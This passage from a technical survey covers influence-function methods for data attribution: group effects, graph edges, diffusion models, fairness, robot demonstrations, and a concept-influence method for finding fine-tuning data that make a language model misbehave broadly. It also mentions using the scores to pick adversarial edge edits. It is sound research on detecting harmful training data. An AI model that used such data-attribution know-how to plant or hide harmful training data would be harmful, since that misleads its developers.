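To check the estimates, Wang, Song and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST for three epochs, then retrained it with the same batch order after removing an example from either the last epoch only or all three. Estimates that followed the training run correlated well with the actual changes in both cases. Influence scores correlated very weakly and were necessarily identical in the two cases.

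They then applied their method to Pythia-410M, a language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found that influence was very high for a brief period at the start, stayed low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. A training experiment supports these estimates. Selecting better batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave nearly the same performance as selecting them throughout. Selecting them only in the opening period, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement.

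Training in stages creates a further difficulty, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) illustrates with a model trained on one dataset and then another. Suppose we want to know the effect of removing an example from the first dataset. The final parameters may minimise the loss on the second dataset but not the combined loss, so the usual derivation has no suitable minimum to start from. The PBRF can supply one by treating the final parameters as optimal, but it still doesn't account for the order of the two stages. Averaging over random orders doesn't help either, because it would mix datasets that the developer chose to keep apart.

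## Second-order formulas for groups of examples and for uncertainty

The influence formula is a first-order expansion, so it is most accurate for small changes to the training data. Many practical questions concern large changes, such as removing all of one supplier's data or one crowdworker's labels. The usual estimate of such a group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores. Keeping second-order terms in the derivation can improve this estimate, and the same terms can help put an interval around a prediction.

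Estimates that are accurate for single examples can add up to an inaccurate total for a group. Suppose the ten-label model is enlarged to 100 labels, 80 of them positive. Removing one negative label raises θ by 0.0513, and the estimate of 0.05 is only 2.5% too small. Removing ten of the twenty negatives raises θ by 0.693, but the ten estimates add up to 0.5, which is 28% too small. Rescaling each estimate to account for that example's leverage of 0.01 raises the total only to 0.505. Together, the ten examples supply a tenth of the curvature, and a Newton step that removes that tenth gives 0.556.

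Examples also interact, which is easiest to see in linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for removing a group S. Let X hold all the training inputs as rows, X_S those of the group, and e_S the group's predictions minus its labels. The prediction for an input x changes by

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ e_S, where M = X_S(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ.

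The diagonal of M holds the leverages. Its other entries, the cross-leverages, measure how strongly one example's label affects the fitted value of another. The inverse expands into the series I + M + M² + …. Keeping only I gives the sum of influence scores, and adding M gives the second-order estimate.

For example, suppose a training set contains five copies of an example with leverage 0.1, and each copy has an influence score of v.

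| Estimate for removing all five copies | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 5v |
| Sum of exact leave-one-out effects | 5.6v |
| Second-order estimate | 7.5v |
| Exact effect | 10v |

Removing one copy changes little because four others remain. Even perfect leave-one-out effects therefore add up to little more than half the group's effect.

### Groups in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how much this matters in regularised logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They tried to make the sums inaccurate by choosing many groups whose members should affect the model in similar ways, such as examples with similar features or with large scores of the same sign for one test example. They then retrained the model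 without each group.

The sums of individual influences ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. But the predicted effects were often far from the actual size, and were usually too small except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. A Newton step that left out the group's curvature was much more accurate, so most of the error came from keeping that curvature in the Hessian.

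The sum is not guaranteed to rank groups this well. For copies of a single example, the Newton step equals the sum divided by one minus the group's total leverage, and this divisor can differ greatly between groups. Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which the sum and the Newton step have opposite signs. For naturally occurring groups, the correlation was close to 1 when each group contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and 0.77 to 0.86 when each group contained one crowdworker's sentences.

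These models are all convex, and Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still treats the sum of individual influences as needing correction.

### Deriving the second-order group score

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, carry the expansion one step further. Let ρ be the fraction of the training examples that belong to the group U. Adding ε to the weight of each example in U, and lowering the other weights so that the total stays the same, gives the objective

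(1 − ερ/(1 − ρ)) R(θ) + (ε/(1 − ρ)) (1/n) Σ_{i∈U} ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss, and at ε = −1 it is the average loss over the examples outside U. Now write the minimiser as θ̂ + εθ₁ + ε²θ₂ + …, set the gradient to zero and collect the powers of ε. The terms in ε give

θ₁ = −s/(1 − ρ), where s = (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ_{i∈U} ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂).

The vector s is the sum of the ordinary estimates of the parameter change. With H_U for the average Hessian of the losses in the group, the terms in ε² give

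θ₂ = (ρ/(1 − ρ)) (I − H⁻¹H_U) θ₁.

A term with the third derivatives of the loss also appears at this order, but Basu, You and Feizi assume that it is small and drop it. Removal means ε = −1, so the parameters move by −θ₁ + θ₂, which is

[(1 − 2ρ)/(1 − ρ)²] s + [ρ/(1 − ρ)²] H⁻¹H_U s.

(The paper's main theorem adds θ₁ and θ₂, which describes extra weight on the group. For removal, the sign of θ₁ flips and that of θ₂ does not.)

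The cross terms are in the last part, because

ρH⁻¹H_U s = (1/n²) Σ_{i∈U} Σ_{j∈U} H⁻¹ ∇²ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zⱼ, θ̂).

The term for each pair (i, j) combines the shift from removing example j with the curvature lost by removing example i. The group's score is the dot product of the total shift and ∇f. Computing it takes one more inverse-Hessian-vector product than the ordinary sum. On MNIST, the average time rose from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds.

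If the group's average curvature matches that of the whole dataset, H_U = H and the shift is s/(1 − ρ). The factor 1/(1 − ρ) is the correction n/(n − k) that Rubinstein and Hopkins use for large random groups. In the 100-label model, the formula gives 0.556, the same as the Newton step.

Other groups are harder to approximate. If a group supplies a share a of the curvature in some direction, the second-order formula multiplies the sum by (1 − 2ρ + a)/(1 − ρ)² in that direction, while the Newton step multiplies it by 1/(1 − a).

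| Examples removed (ρ) | Curvature removed (a) | Second-order factor | Newton factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.00 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the second-order formula predicts that removing most of the data has no effect. The formula is therefore least reliable for large groups whose curvature is unlike that of the remaining examples.

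### The group sizes at which it helps

Basu, You and Feizi compared first-order and second-order estimates with retraining for groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data, mostly for one misclassified test example. With logistic regression on MNIST and random groups, the second-order estimate improved the Pearson correlation only slightly for small groups. The improvement was almost always more than 40% for groups larger than 36% of the data, and over 55% for groups of half the data. For groups drawn from a single class, the improvement was at least 15% at every size, because even a small group of similar examples moves the parameters far in one direction.

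Basu, You and Feizi trained a neural network with two hidden layers on MNIST, added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian, and removed between 10% and 50% of the data. The first- and second-order estimates were both too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order score was marginally better across group sizes but was not useful at any of them.

### Searching for the most influential group

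Finding the group whose removal changes f the most is harder than scoring a given group. Hu and colleagues prove that taking the examples with the highest scores, which would work if scores simply added up, can fail even in linear regression, and they identify three causes.

- **Leverage:** the ordinary score underestimates high-leverage examples more than others, so even the top-ranked single example can be the wrong one.
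- **Amplification:** a cluster of similar examples can have a far larger effect than its individual effects suggest, as with the five copies above.
- **Cancellation:** two examples can each raise f when removed alone, yet removing both raises it less than removing just one. After the first removal, the refitted line can pass on the other side of the remaining point, so removing that point now pulls the prediction back.

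An adaptive search can avoid cancellation by removing the top-ranked example, refitting the model, recomputing the scores and repeating. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair under certain conditions, including that the pair contains the most influential single example. The search can still fail under amplification, because it may never pick the first example from a cluster in which each example looks unimportant on its own.

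The adaptive search found groups with larger average effects than a one-pass ranking did at every group size, in tests on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a two-layer network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. For the network, the search averaged over five models to reduce seed noise and removed five examples at a time to save computation. Selecting up to 50 images for each of 50 test images still took about 28 hours.

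Basu, You and Feizi instead search for groups by maximising the second-order score directly with a relaxed quadratic optimisation. The groups they found scored higher than those from a first-order ranking, but they computed these scores with the same second-order formula, so the result doesn't show that removing these groups has a larger actual effect.

Hu and colleagues also question the LDS, which adds up the scores of the removed examples. A method could do well on the LDS because its scores suit an additive prediction, even if it captures little of how examples interact.

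### Curvature in the measured quantity

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, from May 2026, keeps the first-order estimate of the parameter shift and instead expands f to second order. With uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), u_S for the sum over the group, and H_f for the Hessian of f, the estimated effect of removal is

(1/n) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/(2n²)) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The last term is a sum of uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ over all pairs in the group. In logistic regression, the term for a pair of similar inputs is positive if they have the same label and negative if their labels differ.

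Adding a correct interaction term can make the estimate worse. In the 100-label model, let f be the loss on a new positive label. Removing ten negatives changes f by −0.105, and the ordinary sum gives −0.100. The interaction term adds 0.020, which moves the estimate to −0.080. As in the ten-label model, the ordinary sum was close only because two errors nearly cancelled, and the interaction term corrects only one of them.

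The correction helped in the paper's own experiments, which covered six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 50 groups for each. Most groups contained 400 examples with similar model outputs, a hard case for additive scores. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the ordinary sum's. Basu, You and Feizi's correction gave unstable results on the same groups, and adding it to the interaction term either changed the estimate little or made it substantially worse.

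For selecting data to add, the first-order term changes sign but the interaction term does not. A greedy procedure picks one example at a time, and the score for a candidate i given the examples S already chosen is

−(1/n) ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/n²) u_Sᵀ H_f uᵢ + (1/(2n²)) uᵢᵀ H_f uᵢ.

Lower is better. The middle term penalises a candidate that would affect f in much the same way as the examples already chosen.

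In the largest test, the researchers selected instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned it on a random subset and used the fine-tuned model to compute the scores. For each of seven tasks, they then chose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples (5%) and fine-tuned the original model on those. The table gives average test scores over five seeds.

| Task | Random choice | First-order influence | Interaction-aware |
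|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 |

First-order selection did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks, although the differences on PIQA and ECQA are small. GSM8K alone accounts for more than two thirds of the gap in the averages. Interaction-aware selection beat random choice on every task. Methods that pick examples with similar embeddings did better than interaction-aware selection on GSM8K, where the best reached 58.44, and one was slightly better on ECQA. The greedy step took about 50 seconds per task, after 31 GPU-hours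 of shared computation.

A smaller experiment suggests why first-order selection did so badly. When the researchers selected MNIST images for a small network, the first-order choices came from only a few classes at small budgets, while the interaction-aware choices were as diverse as random ones. Together, the experiments give strong evidence that redundancy matters when selecting data, but weaker evidence that this particular formula is needed, because they include no method that combines first-order scores with a simple diversity rule. They also trained networks on the selected examples alone, whereas the formula estimates the effect of adding examples to an existing training set.

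### Prediction intervals from leave-one-out models

Higher-order terms can also improve estimates for one example at a time. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) uses them to build prediction intervals for a trained network. It starts from the jackknife+, a method by Barber and colleagues that works as follows for a target coverage of 1 − α.

1. For each training example i, train a model without it and record that model's absolute error rᵢ on example i.
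2. For a new input x, compute each model's prediction ŷ₋ᵢ(x).
3. Use roughly the α quantile of the values ŷ₋ᵢ(x) − rᵢ as the lower end of the interval.
4. Use roughly the 1 − α quantile of the values ŷ₋ᵢ(x) + rᵢ as the upper end.

The errors rᵢ are the same for every x, but the spread of the predictions ŷ₋ᵢ(x) makes the interval wider where the model's prediction depends more on individual training examples.

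To avoid training n models, Alaa and van der Schaar estimate their parameters with the series

θ̂₋ᵢ = θ̂ − (1/n) I₁ + (1/(2n²)) I₂ − …

Here I₁ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ is the ordinary influence on the parameters, and I₂ is the second-order influence function,

I₂ = −H⁻¹(T[I₁, I₁] + 2∇²ℓᵢ I₁),

where T contains the third derivatives of the training loss. In practice they stop after I₂ and drop T. For a negative label in the ten-label model, where the ordinary estimate is 0.5 and the exact change is 0.693, the second-order estimate is 0.625 with T but only 0.55 without it. The signs must alternate, as they do in the paper's appendix. The printed algorithm subtracts every term, which would give 0.45 here.

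With the full infinite series, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, so an interval with a 90% target is guaranteed only 80% coverage. The proof relies on the jackknife+ guarantee, so it requires the series to reproduce the retrained models exactly. Alaa and van der Schaar also assume that the loss is differentiable and locally convex around θ̂ and that the Hessian is positive definite. The guarantee does not cover the two-term version they use.

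That version did exceed its 90% target in tests on four small regression datasets. With a network of 100 hidden units, its intervals covered between 93.8% and 99.8% of test values. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units, also exceeded the target on all four datasets. Deep ensembles covered at most 23.6%, but this comparison is questionable because, according to the appendix, their intervals used the variance where one would expect the standard deviation. On a synthetic task, first-order intervals had the same width everywhere, while second-order intervals widened where data were scarce. Computation grows with the number of examples and parameters, which limits the method to small networks and datasets.

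### Why these formulas still need an invertible matrix

All these corrections account for the size of a change, and they assume that the trained model is at a well-behaved minimum. This assumption matters more for the second-order terms because they contain H⁻¹ twice. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 has a weight of 100 in the ordinary score and up to 10,000 in a second-order term, unless the other curvature matrix in that term is also small in that direction.

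Removing a group can also destroy the minimum. Suppose the Hessian has curvature 0.01 in some direction, with 0.05 coming from the group and −0.04 from the other examples. Without the group, the loss curves downwards in that direction and there is no nearby minimum to estimate. Adding damping of λ = 0.02 only raises the curvature to −0.02, so a λ that is large enough for the full Hessian may be too small after the group is removed. The damped Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this problem because no example contributes negative curvature to it.

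The papers' own network experiments show that a second-order formula supplements damping or a better curvature matrix and does not replace them. Basu, You and Feizi had to damp the Hessian and still found no significant correlation. The interaction-aware estimator uses a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, and Hu and colleagues use EK-FAC. The interaction-aware results suggest that adding a second-order formula can be worthwhile in a network, at least for groups of similar examples.

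Adding more terms to the series cannot capture an effect that depends on retraining reaching a different minimum. For the odd example in the network with one hidden unit, every term of the damped series is zero. The discriminative jackknife would therefore compute a leave-one-out error of 0, whereas retraining from u₂ = 0 gives an error of 1. If many examples were like this one, its intervals would be too narrow no matter how many terms it used.

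## Influence formulas derived for a particular model or quantity

The standard formula assumes that one example's loss drops out of the training average and that f depends on the data only through the parameters. Some questions do not fit these assumptions. Deleting a link in a graph changes the inputs of many examples at once, and a robot's success at a task is not a loss on any example. For such cases, one can adapt the derivation in two places.

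One is the perturbation, meaning whatever changes in the training data. If some loss terms leave the average and others enter it, the estimated shift in the parameters is

(1/n) H⁻¹ (g_out − g_in),

where g_out is the summed gradient of the losses that leave and g_in that of the losses that enter. Ordinary removal has g_in = 0.

The influence formula also depends on the measured quantity, f. Changing f changes only the factor ∇f, unless f also depends directly on what is removed, in which case the formula needs a second term.

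### Deleting an edge from a graph

A graph neural network can classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so after k layers a node's representation depends on every node within k steps. The Cora dataset, for example, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, and the network trains on the labels of only 140 papers.

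Deleting an edge changes the representations of all the nodes that received information through it. It also changes the weights of nearby edges, because these depend on how many neighbours each node has. It doesn't remove a term from the average loss, because an edge has no loss of its own.

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the problem convex by working with Simple Graph Convolution, a graph network without nonlinear activations. The network's layers reduce to a single mixing of the node features, followed by logistic regression. The mixing has no trained parameters, so the mixed features play the same role as frozen embeddings.

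Deleting an edge changes the mixed features of node v from φᵥ to φᵥ′. Chen and colleagues treat this as removing one example and adding another with the same label, which gives the score

(1/n) ∇fᵀH⁻¹ Σᵥ [∇ℓ(φᵥ) − ∇ℓ(φᵥ′)],

where the sum runs over the training nodes. Removing a whole node deletes all its edges and, if it is a training node, its own loss as well. (In the printed formula for that case, the node's own loss has the wrong sign. This is probably a misprint, since the scores matched retraining well.)

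On three citation graphs, the scores for nodes and edges had Spearman correlations of 0.847 to 0.981 with the change in loss after retraining. The correlation for edges fell as the L2 penalty got weaker, as the paper's error bound suggests. But the bound is too loose to guarantee that the error is smaller than the effect, because one of its two terms is as large as the upper limit on the estimated parameter change.

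Chen and colleagues also used the linear model as a surrogate for an ordinary, nonlinear graph convolutional network (GCN). When they removed the 5% of edges that looked most helpful in the linear model, the GCN's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 72.8% on Cora and from 79.8% to 64.1% on PubMed, another citation graph.

### The extra term for nonlinear graph networks

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* derives a formula for the nonlinear network itself, for both adding and deleting edges. It starts from a version of the PBRF that raises the loss on the original graph and lowers it on the edited one, while keeping the model close to its trained state. To first order, this gives the same difference of gradients as before, with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix G + λI in place of H.

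The new part comes from f. The prediction for a test node depends on the parameters and also on the graph through which the node receives information. Let A be the adjacency matrix, whose entry A_uv is 1 if nodes u and v are linked and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, a small change in the graph changes f(θ, A) by

∇_θfᵀ dθ + Σ (∂f/∂A_uv) dA_uv.

Deleting the edge between u and v lowers A_uv and A_vu from 1 to 0, so the full estimate is

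(1/n) ∇_θfᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹ Σ [∇ℓ on the old graph − ∇ℓ on the new graph] − (∂f/∂A_uv + ∂f/∂A_vu).

Adding an edge reverses the sign of the last term.

A small example shows why this term matters. Suppose a network has one weight θ, which multiplies the sum of a node's own feature and its neighbours' features, and every feature is 1. Nine of the ten training nodes have no neighbours and a target of 1. The tenth has a target of 2 and is linked only to a test node. With squared error, θ = 1 fits all ten, and the prediction for the test node is 2.

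Without the link, the tenth node's input is only 1, and refitting raises θ to 1.1. The test node's input is also 1, so its prediction falls from 2 to 1.1, a change of −0.9. The parameter term alone gives +0.15, which has the wrong sign. The extra term adds −1, for a total of −0.85, which is close to the actual change.

In a four-layer GCN trained on Cora, the two terms were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so the parameter term cannot stand in for both. The full estimate had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the measured changes, and still reached 0.84 when the researchers added 100 edges at once. The older formula, applied directly to the GCN, had a correlation of 0.09 for a measure of how much distant nodes affect a node's representation, and 0.14 for a measure of how much neighbouring nodes' representations differ.

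But the researchers tested the two formulas against different targets. For the older one, they retrained on the edited graph from the original initialisation. For the new one, they minimised the edge-edit PBRF starting from the trained parameters. The new formula is derived to approximate the result of that minimisation, so the correlation of 0.95 does not show that it predicts the results of retraining.

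When the researchers edited the edges whose scores indicated a lower validation loss and trained on the edited graph, accuracy on Cora rose from 81.0% to 82.1%. Choosing the edits with the older formula gave 80.9%. The gains on two other citation graphs were 0.3 and 0.8 points, within the margins of error.

The scores can also guide attacks. Editing 5% of Cora's edges lowered the GCN's accuracy to 78.4% with the new formula and 80.6% with the older one. Chen and colleagues' surrogate attack lowered accuracy more than either, but the experiments differ too much to rank the methods. The older formula may therefore be useful on a linear surrogate even though it performs badly on the nonlinear network.

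### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, it sees an image with noise ε added at a random level t and predicts the noise. The loss on an image x is the average of

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, θ)‖²

over noise levels and draws of the noise, where xₜ is the noisy image and ε̂ is the network's prediction. The perturbation is the usual one, removing images from the training set. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, work out what to use for f and for the curvature matrix.

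In a copyright dispute, the natural choice of f is the log-probability that the model generates a given image. This is hard to compute for a diffusion model, and its gradient is harder still. They consider three substitutes:

- the training loss on the image;
- the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability;
- the probability of the whole sequence of denoising steps that produced the image.

The training loss and the ELBO add up the same terms, one for each noise level, but weight them differently.

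The Gauss–Newton matrix again depends on which quantity is treated as the network's output. If the output is the predicted noise, the loss is a squared error with constant curvature, and the matrix is the average of 2JᵀJ. If the output is exp(−ℓ) instead, the matrix is the empirical Fisher matrix. The first matrix equals the Hessian if the predicted noise is linear in the parameters, while the second equals it only if exp(−ℓ) is linear in them.

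The case where the predicted noise is a single parameter θ shows the difference. The loss (ε − θ)² has curvature 2 regardless of the error ε − θ. For one draw of the noise, the squared gradient is 4(ε − θ)², which is 0.04 when the error is 0.1 and 4 when the error is 1. Earlier adaptations of TRAK to diffusion models in effect use the empirical Fisher, while Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues recommend the first split.

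For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, the network has 3,072 outputs, so computing J directly takes too much computation. The method instead samples artificial noise targets centred on the network's own prediction, much as one samples labels for a classifier, and averages the products of the resulting gradients. EK-FAC and a damping term then make the matrix invertible.

This method had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting they tried. They also removed the 2% or 10% of training images that each method ranked as most influential on a generated image, then retrained. Removing the images picked by their method changed the loss more than removing those picked by the other methods.

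### Results that contradict the theory

Several experimental results do not fit the derivation. Under the derivation, the gradient of the ELBO should predict how the ELBO changes after retraining, but the gradient of the training loss predicted those changes better. Similarly, the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower level well, sometimes much better than the lower level's own loss.

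An earlier method, D-TRAK, similarly replaces the loss with the squared norm of the predicted noise, ‖ε̂‖². This substitution has no theoretical justification, but it raised the LDS. A better LDS does not show that the theory behind a method is right, which also applies to TRAK's departures from its own derivation.

The signs of the predictions were also often wrong. The formula predicted that removing some groups of images would raise the loss on a generated image and that removing others would lower it. In practice, removal nearly always raised it. This may be partly due to the formula itself. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence scores for any f also sum to zero. Unless all the scores are zero, some must be negative, even if removing any one of the images would make the model worse.

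Another problem with f is that, with enough training data, the log-probability of a generated image was almost the same whichever half of the data Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues removed. An accurate score for one artist's work would then be close to zero, and a ranking of such scores would mean little. They still consider influence functions useful for exploring a model and curating its data, but think more work is needed for uses that require accurate numbers, such as copyright.

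*Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the structure of diffusion models to calculate how training examples affect the generated samples and the score function, which guides the denoising. It does not estimate a change in the network's weights, so it needs neither the inverse Hessian nor the assumption that the weights minimise a strictly convex loss.

### Gaps between groups

In the remaining cases the perturbation is again ordinary removal or reweighting, and only f changes. Li and Liu use it to measure unfairness. One criterion, equal opportunity, requires a classifier to recognise positive cases equally often in two groups, such as men and women. The rate of correct predictions has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the loss:

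f = |L₁ − L₀|,

where L₁ and L₀ are the average validation losses on the positive cases in each group. If L₁ is the larger, ∇f = ∇L₁ − ∇L₀, and the fairness score is the influence score for L₁ minus the score for L₀.

Suppose L₁ is 0.5 and L₀ is 0.3, and removing an example would lower L₁ by 0.02 and raise L₀ by 0.01. The example's fairness score is −0.03, so the gap should shrink from 0.20 to 0.17. A score for the overall loss would mostly hide this, because the two effects partly cancel. The new formula requires the loss to track the rate of correct predictions. It also becomes unreliable near a gap of zero, where the absolute value has a kink and a large enough change reverses which group has the higher loss.

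Li and Liu then use the scores to reweight the training data. They lower each example's weight by an amount wᵢ between 0 and 1. With Fᵢ for its fairness score and Uᵢ for its score on the total validation loss, they solve a linear program:

minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢFᵢ = −f and Σ wᵢUᵢ ≤ 0.

The first constraint closes the estimated gap, and the second keeps the estimated loss from rising. They prove that some choice of weights reduces the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss, provided that the gradients of the two quantities are not multiples of each other and the training gradients span the parameter space. The proof relies on the scores summing to zero. Adding the same constant to every wᵢ then changes neither estimate, so one can shift the weights until none is negative.

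The guarantee applies to the estimates, not to the retrained model. On census data, both kinds of score predicted the effect of removing single examples well, but their errors were larger when groups of 250 were removed. Li and Liu therefore add two adjustable constants to the constraints and tune them on the validation data.

After retraining, the equal-opportunity gap usually shrank and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, whereas most competing methods lost accuracy. The method also sometimes lost a little accuracy under a second criterion, demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Some loss is unavoidable when the groups have different rates of positive labels. In the census data, 31% of men and 11% of women have incomes above $50,000, the positive label, so even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity.

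### A robot's success rate

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy the actions in human demonstrations. The training loss measures how well the robot copies them, but a robot can copy well on average and still drop the object. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes f to be the expected return J, where the return is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one.

The difficulty is that J depends on the physics of the task, which nobody can differentiate. A standard trick from reinforcement learning gets round this. Write J as the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible runs τ, where p is a run's probability and R its return. Since ∇p = p∇log p,

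∇J = average over runs of R(τ) ∇log p(τ).

The log-probability of a run is a sum of terms for the robot's choices and terms for how the world responds. Only the robot's choices depend on θ, so the physics drops out:

∇J = average over runs of R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in situation s. Putting this into the influence formula gives each demonstration's effect on J. Because higher values of J are better, a positive score now marks a harmful demonstration.

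In practice, Agia and colleagues average over a number of recorded runs, which introduces sampling noise that a test loss does not have. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

Tests of the method on a real robot arm used 25 recorded runs per task. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf without toplling another book stacked on top. The original policy often produced the wrong motion because that motion had usually appeared with a white background in the demonstrations. Filtering the demonstrations and retraining raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. An alternative method that compares successful and failed runs seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

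In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Most demonstrations used sliding, but the researchers had changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin, so it failed every time. After data curation and retraining, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

The derivation does not explain this second success. If every run fails, J is already at its minimum of −1, so its gradient is zero and every demonstration's exact score is zero. The estimate from 25 runs is nonzero and ranks demonstrations by how much they supported the actions in the failed runs. This ranking is sensible when one bad strategy causes every failure. Subtracting the average return, a common way to reduce noise in such estimates, would have set all the scores to zero.

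On one simulated task, filtering the data did not help, because removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse. The comparisons also omit influence scores based on the ordinary loss, so they show that the whole procedure works but not how much of the gain comes from the new f.

### The direction of a concept inside a language model

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare a new f directly with a loss. They want to find the fine-tuning data that make a language model behave badly in general. The loss on one response captures this general behavior poorly. For example, they asked a fine-tuned model about getting revenge, and its violent answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Loss-based scores pointed to training texts about legal terms and tax relief, while their method pointed to texts about criminality and conspiracy theories.

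Their f is an activation inside the model. Let a(x, θ) be the vector of activations at one layer for an input x, and let v be a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Then f = vᵀa(x, θ), and with J_x for the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the score is

(1/n) vᵀJ_x H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

A negative score means that removing z would weaken the trait. The new assumption is that v represents the trait and continues to do so as the model changes.

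Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula until it needs no gradients. Replacing H with the identity, and ignoring how the derivatives of the activations differ between inputs, leaves vᵀ∇_aℓ, where ∇_aℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Moving against this gradient makes the training response more likely. They approximate that move by the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response to the same prompt. Projecting this difference onto v gives projection difference, a method proposed in earlier work. Dropping the model's own response leaves the simplest method, the vector filter, which projects the training example's activations onto v. This derivation shows how the methods are related but does not bound the error.

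The main tests used four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the training examples, removed the top-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how evil the answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, ahead of loss-based influence. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on maths problems with wrong solutions, which have little obvious connection to evil.

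Projection difference gave the best results for sycophancy on two of the datasets. The methods also differed greatly in how long they took to score 1,000 examples, even without counting the preparation of the inverse matrix for the first two.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Loss-based influence | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Vector filter | 57 s |

The advantage was less clear on OASST1, a real dataset of conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest also gave a conversational score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method. Concept Influence did better than loss-based influence when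 the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error.

These experiments show that the rankings are useful for filtering. They do not compare the predicted change in activation with the actual change after retraining, so the accuracy of the scores remains untested.

### The inverse matrix remains

A new perturbation or a new quantity f changes the outer factors of the influence formula, but the inverse Hessian remains between them. Each method that estimates a change in the weights therefore still depends on a convex model or an altered curvature matrix.

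| Method | Curvature matrix | What makes it invertible |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, edges | Hessian of a linear graph model | Convex loss with an L2 penalty |
| *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* | Gauss–Newton | Damping between 0.0001 and 0.1 |
| Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, diffusion | EK-FAC | Damping |
| Li and Liu, fairness | Hessian of a logistic regression or of a network's last layer | Convex loss with an L2 penalty |
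| Agia and colleagues, robots | Gauss–Newton, as in TRAK | Random projection to fewer dimensions |
| Kowal and colleagues, concepts | EK-FAC | Damping of 0.001 |

The choice of matrix can also determine how much tuning the damping λ needs. In the diffusion experiments, TRAK and D-TRAK often failed when λ was too small and lost accuracy when it was not tuned to the problem. With EK-FAC and the recommended split, almost any sufficiently small λ worked reasonably well. This is a practical advantage because tuning λ for the LDS requires training many diffusion models first.

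## Measured accuracy and cost across the strategies

Most accuracy figures so far come from papers that report tests of their own method on their own networks, with anywhere from one example to half the data removed, so they can't be used to rank the strategies. A fair comparison requires applying several methods to the same trained models, which few studies have done.

### Benchmarks with shared retrained models

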